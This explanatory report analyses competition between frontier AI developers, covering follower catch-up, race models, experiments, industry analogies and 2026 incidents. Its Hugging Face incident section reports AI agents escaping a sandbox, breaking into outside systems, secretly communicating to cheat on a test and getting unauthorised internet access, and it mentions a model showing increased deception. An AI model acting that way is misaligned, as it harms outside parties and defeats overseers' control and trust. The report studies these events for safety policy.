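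### How followers catch up

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and the leader can't easily prevent it while selling access to the public. But distillation mainly brings a follower closer to the leader's latest released model, and the follower can't use it to copy a model that only the leader's staff can access.

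Published research lets other developers skip experiments that have already failed. A leader can also deny them this help by keeping its research secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This secrecy may slow reckless rivals, but it also protects Anthropic's lead and makes METR's conclusions harder to check.

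Researchers who change jobs bring their knowledge of which methods worked to their new employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If AI came to do most of the research, fewer people would know enough to carry a method to a rival.

A rival could quickly close the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The rival would then have the whole model, but would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. In August the company believed it had not reached that point, but METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic may already have passed it.

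Diminishing returns also help followers, because the leader reaches the hard problems first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that putting 100 times as many researchers on a problem speeds up progress only about 30 times. OpenAI expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. That would slow the leader, but it would also favour whoever owns or rents the most chips. A Chinese developer could learn every American method and still have too few chips to run as many experiments.

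### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag has risen from three months to four. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when the paper's data ended in mid-2026. The smallest lag it records is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China is behind, unless Chinese companies have better models that they have not published.

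The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

Estimates of the trend also conflict. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest a month earlier, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3. Yet SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1, close to the 95.5 it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o. The choice of tests and a single release can evidently change the estimated gap by several months.

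These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen. If the leading developer uses each model privately for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is really seven.

### Telling a widening lead from a stable one

A lead can compound while the lag in months stays the same, as it does at six months in the worked example, so comparing abilities on the same date is more informative. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index. At the 14 points a year that it estimates for the frontier, 8 points would take about seven months. The leaders may therefore have sped up recently, although one unusually large release would produce the same pattern. The index has no natural zero, so it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. Ratios would be meaningful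 for the length of task a model can finish, or for its cost to do a fixed piece of work.

Growth rates are a more direct test of whether a lead is widening, because the leader would be improving faster than its followers. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with 1.4 times when every developer's models are included. OpenAI's own version of the index shows progress of 16.4 points a year, only 17 percent above Epoch AI's 14. Anthropic could be pulling away. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

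In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. That argument is much harder to sustain when unreleased internal models are included.

Whether a small lead lasts also depends on how much progress each extra unit of AI research effort produces. At OpenAI, agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, far more than the pace of progress did. The two figures cover different periods, and some models built with that help may not be finished, so this only weakly suggests that returns are diminishing. Followers would have a good chance of catching up if each doubling of effort brought less improvement than the last, but even a six-month lead could be dangerous if the improvement held steady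 or grew.

OpenAI wants the law to require developers to report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Those reports could show whether one company was increasing its lead only if they included unreleased models and the same private tests were run at every frontier developer on the same dates. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

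## Why competing developers may trade safety for speed

A developer that expects a small lead to grow into lasting dominance has a strong reason to take risks to get ahead. Safety work uses staff, chips and time that could go into making its systems more capable. If one of those systems goes badly wrong, the harm also falls on rivals who were more careful. Several mathematical models of this situation help to show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, though none can show how likely a catastrophe is.

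### The original race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

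Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, all choosing safety level s, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

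s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skipping precautions gains a team little when differences in capability mostly decide the race.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

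| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when skipping precautions is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak sees little chance of winning unless it skips them, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skip some to stay ahead.

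Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table, but it can lower the risk under other conditions. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams trade safety for speed in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it would cut the risk from 60 to 20 percent for five teams that do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Enmity may be especially high between rival states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

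How information affects a race depends on what the teams learn and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, and learning how capable a rival is can make the race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop AI over time and decide when to stop for good, and there, learning that a rival has stopped can make the race safer. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger outweighs what it could gain by continuing alone. If they find out too slowly, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

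### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the choice between speed and delay. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control.

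Slowing down gives safety research more time, so developers know more about controlling each new system by the time it arrives. But they also spend longer exposed to the dangers of the systems they already have. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month". Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, and it adds up over time. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

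A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the hazard saved is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth for each month it arrives later.
- κ is how strongly the contest rewards speed. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.
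- π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end of the race. The developers keep the rest in equal parts, whoever wins.

The formula compares one developer's gains and losses from delay. Each developer creates one Nth of the total hazard, so if it alone slows down by a month, it saves one Nth of the value of a month. It loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning the prize. Setting the saving equal to the total loss and multiplying by N gives the hurdle.

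Discounting counts N times because of the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by one developer would destroy what all N developers stand to gain, but a developer deciding alone considers only its own loss. With three developers, each ignores two-thirds of the loss its speed might cause the industry.

Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the industry's value. The hurdle then has three parts:

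- 0.25 percent for discounting.
- 0.50 percent for the hazard externality, which is (N − 1)r.
- 7.5 percent for the contest, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

Together they add up to a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that slows every developer equally, the hurdle is 0.25 percent, because nobody loses ground to a rival and the industry counts all of the hazard. A month of delay that saved 5 percent would gain the industry 20 times what it lost, yet each racing developer would refuse it.

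The contest dominates even though it is far from winner-take-all. With κ at 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Contests like this can distort decisions even when no catastrophe is possible. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for most of a market and finds that they invest more than the returns to society justify.

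### What the baseline implies, and what it assumes

A month of delay saves more hazard when developers are moving fast. Developers therefore slow down until the value of another month falls to their hurdle, and a lower hurdle leads to a much slower pace. Gan calculates these results:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
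| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Capability still advances under the common rule, despite the tiny share of computing power, because total computing power in the model doubles every six months.

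These probabilities follow from the inputs of a scenario and are not estimates about real developers. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan did not measure κ either, but assumed that three racing developers would devote half of their computing power to capability and chose the κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it can't be evidence that developers are racing.

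These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. If it is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

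It is also hard to say how much of the risk comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality, because the two multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing the contest alone lowers the baseline risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if developers already counted all of the hazard from their own research, the risk would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would provide only the remaining 39 percent of the improvement. Gan finds that publishing every discovery immediately would remove both the contest and the externality.

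The strength of the contest, κ, depends on whether a lead lasts. Halving κ lowers the risk with three developers to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. If Furman is right that customers can easily switch suppliers, κ should be low for ordinary business uses. If AI research lets a leader keep extending its lead, κ could be much higher.

Better safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race. Gan considers a case where developers learn 25 percent more from safety research each month. If they kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 61 percent, which trades about a quarter of that safety gain for speed and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

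In the model, each developer also sets a single share of computing power for the whole period, whereas real developers could speed up after falling behind or slow down after pulling ahead. The payoffs exclude revenue from customers along the way and all harm to people outside the industry. Even the common rule maximises only the developers' joint payoff. The public would lose far more in a catastrophe and might prefer an even slower pace, although that would also delay new medicines and other benefits.

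### How the number of developers changes the risk

In Gan's baseline, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Each additional developer is another rival to take the prize from, and each developer then counts a smaller part of the harm it might cause.

This result relies on Gan's questionable assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, which makes each of four developers less dangerous than each of three. That might make sense if all of them ran into the same danger at about the same time, but less so if every new system brings its own chance of escaping control.

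Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer creates a fixed amount of hazard. The formula then gives hurdles of about 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five developers. The hurdle falls beyond three developers because the prize becomes a smaller part of an industry in which more companies have a business to lose. Each developer can then spend a smaller share of its computing power on capability. But the total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

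Both versions give every new developer its own full supply of computing power. Breaking up an existing company would instead divide the same chips and staff among several smaller ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. As a result, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level, arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

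They also identify a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that achieves it, though the companies still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a company might as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions of dollars in it.

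Whether giving each company more resources is dangerous depends on the same critical number of companies. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. They raise the risk in a crowded market, but can lower it when there are few companies, because developers also spend more on safety. Limits on chips could therefore make a crowded race safer but increase the risk once only a few developers remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that reducing the number of competitors and giving each more support could work better than restricting resources alone.

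Having fewer rivals would not necessarily make the risk small, because a company that cares only about profit may accept a large risk even without competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company keeps going as long as a small advance would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard it adds. One set of their illustrative numbers implies that a company whose rival had made no progress would stop once the chance of disaster reached 44 percent. Two evenly matched companies could continue until it reached 78 percent.

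All of these models assume that no developer wants a disaster. They leave out the possibility that the last remaining developer deliberately uses its position against everyone else, so they can't show how many developers there should be.

### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger will not frighten everyone into waiting when the winner takes everything and all sides share the loss.

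Two players can each deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe, and the leader gains V while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, whether it leads or follows, so the size of D doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/q.

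Suppose the cost is 1 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Each player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds 1.25. If each player loses 10 in a catastrophe, the leader's expected payoff is positive only when the prize exceeds 3.75, and the two players' combined expected payoff is positive only above 6.25. If each loses 100, these thresholds rise to 26.25 and 51.25, but the players still prefer to lead once the prize exceeds 1.25. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a player would deploy despite expecting to lose. This region widens as the losses from a catastrophe increase.

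Believing that a rival is careless makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, letting the rival go first would add an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of deploying. The developer would then deploy for any prize above zero, because fear of catastrophe now makes it hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one of them can be right. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

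The size of the catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if, when that player holds back, the other deploys a system that is just as dangerous. If holding back gave both sides a real chance to wait until the technology was safer, it would reduce the expected loss, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable once the risk from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not started racing, whereas the United States and China already have.

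That reply is weaker if rivals can still influence each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies are also in the middle of a race, and they stop in time if each can quickly see the other stop. So the disagreement is largely about whether restraint would be visible and whether a rival would respond to it. Gan finds that one developer slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule.

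The players' preference for leading also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. If the runner-up received a quarter of the prize in Tan's example, the prize value at which the players prefer to lead would double to 2.5. If they split the prize equally, neither would have any reason to go first.

### Where competition can make products safer

In many markets, competition encourages companies to make their products safer, because customers leave a company whose products harm them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several companies that build products on it. In its example, competing travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake costs the agency money through fines or damage to its reputation. The agencies and the supplier can both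 reduce mistakes by paying for more safety training.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from its competitors. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. For three agencies whose services score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about 1.67 times as much to that agency as to the industry as a whole. The desire to take business from rivals also drives Gan's race, but in Tsoy's model it leads agencies to invest in safety instead of speed.

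This comparison is with what the same companies would spend if they coordinated to maximise their joint profits, so it doesn't show that adding competitors makes each company safer. As more agencies enter the market, each one sells less and has less to gain from preventing mistakes. In the same example, going from two agencies to five makes a cost reduction worth almost a third less to each agency, so each aims for a lower level of safety.

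The model's supplier may spend too little on safety training. This training helps every agency at once, but the supplier negotiates fees with each agency separately and captures only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription, captures half of the gains, and needs four times as much data to make its training twice as useful. If the agencies also pay for some training of their own, the supplier collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that agreement. A supplier with more customers can gain more in fees, so it invests more.

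Tsoy also considers several competing suppliers. Competition lowers the fees that agencies pay, but it doesn't change how much money a safer model saves, so spending on safety stays the same. The number of suppliers therefore has no effect on safety in this model, though it matters a lot in the race models.

### Which assumptions produce the opposite results

The models differ mainly in who is harmed when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, a chatbot's mistakes hurt its own agency and benefit competitors. In the race models, everyone suffers from a catastrophe, so a developer gains no advantage over its rivals by preventing one. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

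Another difference is that an agency pays for safety with money and can still open for business on the same day as its competitors, while a racing developer gives up time or computing power and may lose the prize by falling behind. Tsoy also assumes that no agency can use AI to drive the others out of the market, but Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets close to nothing.

Frontier developers face both situations at once. They sell products to customers who can leave, and they compete to build systems that might give the winner a lasting advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because it is hard to separate a safer product from a better one. But it also argues that they neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading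 companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to customers and may also make it easier to control. But checking whether an unreleased model could escape from the company's computers wins few customers and can delay the next model. Competing developers will therefore probably do best at preventing failures that customers notice and can blame on one company, and worst at preventing dangers that arise before a product has any customers.

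## What experiments, other industries and AI companies show about competition and safety

The race models assume that people who might lose to a rival take risks they would otherwise avoid. Researchers have tested this indirectly, by watching people play simplified races and by studying competition in banking, aviation and science. The accidents and resignations of 2026 also give some idea of how AI developers behave under pressure.

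### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

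In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices were dangerous only for a player who won or tied. That player might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The rules imply these expected earnings for one player in a nine-round race:

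| How the two players choose | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a cautious rival wins the whole prize but runs a 10 percent chance of losing everything. The cautious rival ends up with 8.6 points instead of 59. A little recklessness therefore benefits a player in all three groups unless the other player responds, which may be why the level of risk made so little difference.

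Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. They did not play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, as Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played, although the researchers had expected it to.

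The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous one. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had just chosen Safe. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would therefore have about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

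The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more risk-taking in the estimates. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

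Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the hazard externality, which accounts for much of the race models' results.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17 percent of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). Google's three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time, and people averaged 56 percent. All the players faced the same rules and prizes, so competition alone did not determine how much risk each one took.

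Instructions had a much larger effect. In a related test, describing a company's executive as keen on risk instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by about 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer left such decisions to AI agents, its instructions to them might matter more than what its rivals did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't match the steady rise in danger that several race models predict, but they are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs changed along with the number of companies, and the language models may not have followed the game properly. A smaller language model that Pham and colleagues checked in detail recalled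 the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time.

### Competition in banking

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley proposed that a bank that expects large future profits is careful because it would lose them if it failed.

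Suppose a bank can earn $5 million safely, or take a gamble with a 60 percent chance of earning $20 million and a 40 percent chance of failure. If it fails, deposit insurance repays the depositors, and the owners lose only the bank's future profits. The gamble is better for the owners unless those future profits are worth more than $17.5 million. If new competitors cut the value of those profits from $30 million to $10 million, the owners go from doing better with the safe choice to doing better with the gamble.

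Keeley tested the idea on large American banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were loosening limits on where banks could expand. He treated a high stock-market value relative to a bank's assets as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were less likely to fail.

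*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), by John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló, reaches the opposite conclusion. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, which may lead its borrowers to take more risk and default more often. For example, a business might borrow $100 and repay it only if its project succeeds. One project has a 95 percent chance of returning $120, and another has a 70 percent chance of returning $125. At 5 percent interest, the business expects to keep $14.25 from the safer project and $14 from the riskier one. At 10 percent, it expects to keep $9.50 and $10.50, so it switches to the riskier project.

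Boyd, De Nicoló and Abu Jalal then looked for this effect in data on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006), they found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo, showed that the lower interest rates competition brings can make borrowers safer but also leave the bank with less income to cover its losses. In their model, the risk of failure can fall as the first few competitors arrive and rise as more follow.

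Keeley's mechanism fits frontier developers better than Boyd and De Nicoló's. A developer with a profitable business has more to lose from a disaster than one that is barely surviving, and outsiders would bear much of the damage, as the deposit insurer does when a bank fails. Boyd and De Nicoló's effect depends on customers taking more risk when prices are high. But a developer decides for itself how carefully to train and test its systems, so cheaper AI would not make that decision safer.

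### Competition in aviation and science

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. Competition can lower profits, but so can bad management, which might also cause accidents directly. American airlines kept getting safer after 1978, when the government let them compete freely on fares and routes, though they still had to meet federal safety rules and aircraft were improving. Rose's results therefore suggest that a company short of money may neglect safety, but they are weaker evidence that competition causes this neglect.

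Research in structural biology comes closer to a race for a single prize. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and want to be the first to publish each one. They deposit their results in a public database, along with standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to estimate how much attention its structure would attract. The proteins expected to attract the most attention drew more competing teams, who finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

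Promising proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at research groups whose job was to fill the database and who cared less about publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was weaker in those groups, as one would expect if competition caused part of the link.

The prize in these races is fairly small. In *Scooped!*, another study of the same field, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received about 20 percent fewer citations. Scientists evidently cut corners even when the winner doesn't take all. But other teams can redo a poor protein structure, and the scientists who rushed it risk little more than their reputations. An AI catastrophe couldn't be redone, and developers would risk much more than their reputations. They might therefore be more careful than biologists, or the same haste might do far more damage.

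### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

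OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to cheat on a test. They discussed tasks with each other, although they weren't supposed to be able to communicate. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents objected that what the group was doing was wrong, and a few refused to take part.

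OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training that had reinforced cheating and to agents that kept going when a task was impossible. It had also run these tests without protections it used elsewhere. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent getting unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

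OpenAI does not name rivalry among the causes of the incident, though the company has little reason to publicize it. Race models predict shortcuts such as leaving tests unmonitored, because monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. But a developer with no rivals might also skip such a demanding precaution if it thought monitoring was unnecessary. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer's precautions were inadequate, but it does little to show that competition was the reason.

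### What OpenAI paused afterwards

OpenAI first stopped running its best models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

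The incident was part of the reason, but OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company's policy committed it to pausing development of a model that reached this level of capability.

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic, which had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is consistent with the race models, because the incident had probably raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger. Competition for staff can also reward caution, as competition for customers does. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

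In September OpenAI held back another model, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Competition therefore doesn't make restraint impossible, but it might make pauses shorter or rarer, and nobody knows how long OpenAI would have waited if it had no rivals. The incident led safety experts to call for coordinated pacing, which would mean that companies lose less ground to rivals by waiting.

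### Cuts to safety testing

Reports about pre-release testing link haste to competition more directly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The sources described the testing as less thorough and said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

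Competition became much fiercer between the two releases, but other things changed too. A developer that releases models more often may need less time for each one, especially if it has automated some of its tests and the new model resembles the last. The number of days is therefore a rough measure of care. The sources' complaints about quality and their explanation for the rush are stronger evidence. But the sources were describing one company over a short period, and OpenAI's delays to Astra show that it can also lengthen the process while competition remains intense.

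### Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon left two months before receiving any company shares (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Giving up that money makes it more likely that Coxon was sincere, and experience at both companies makes the accusation more informative. But a researcher can see that colleagues are rushing without knowing whether they would slow down if they had no rival.

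David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major releases, resigned a few weeks later and gave a different explanation. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise. He also wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Voice of Sikkim reported that Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning, and that he thinks stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies.

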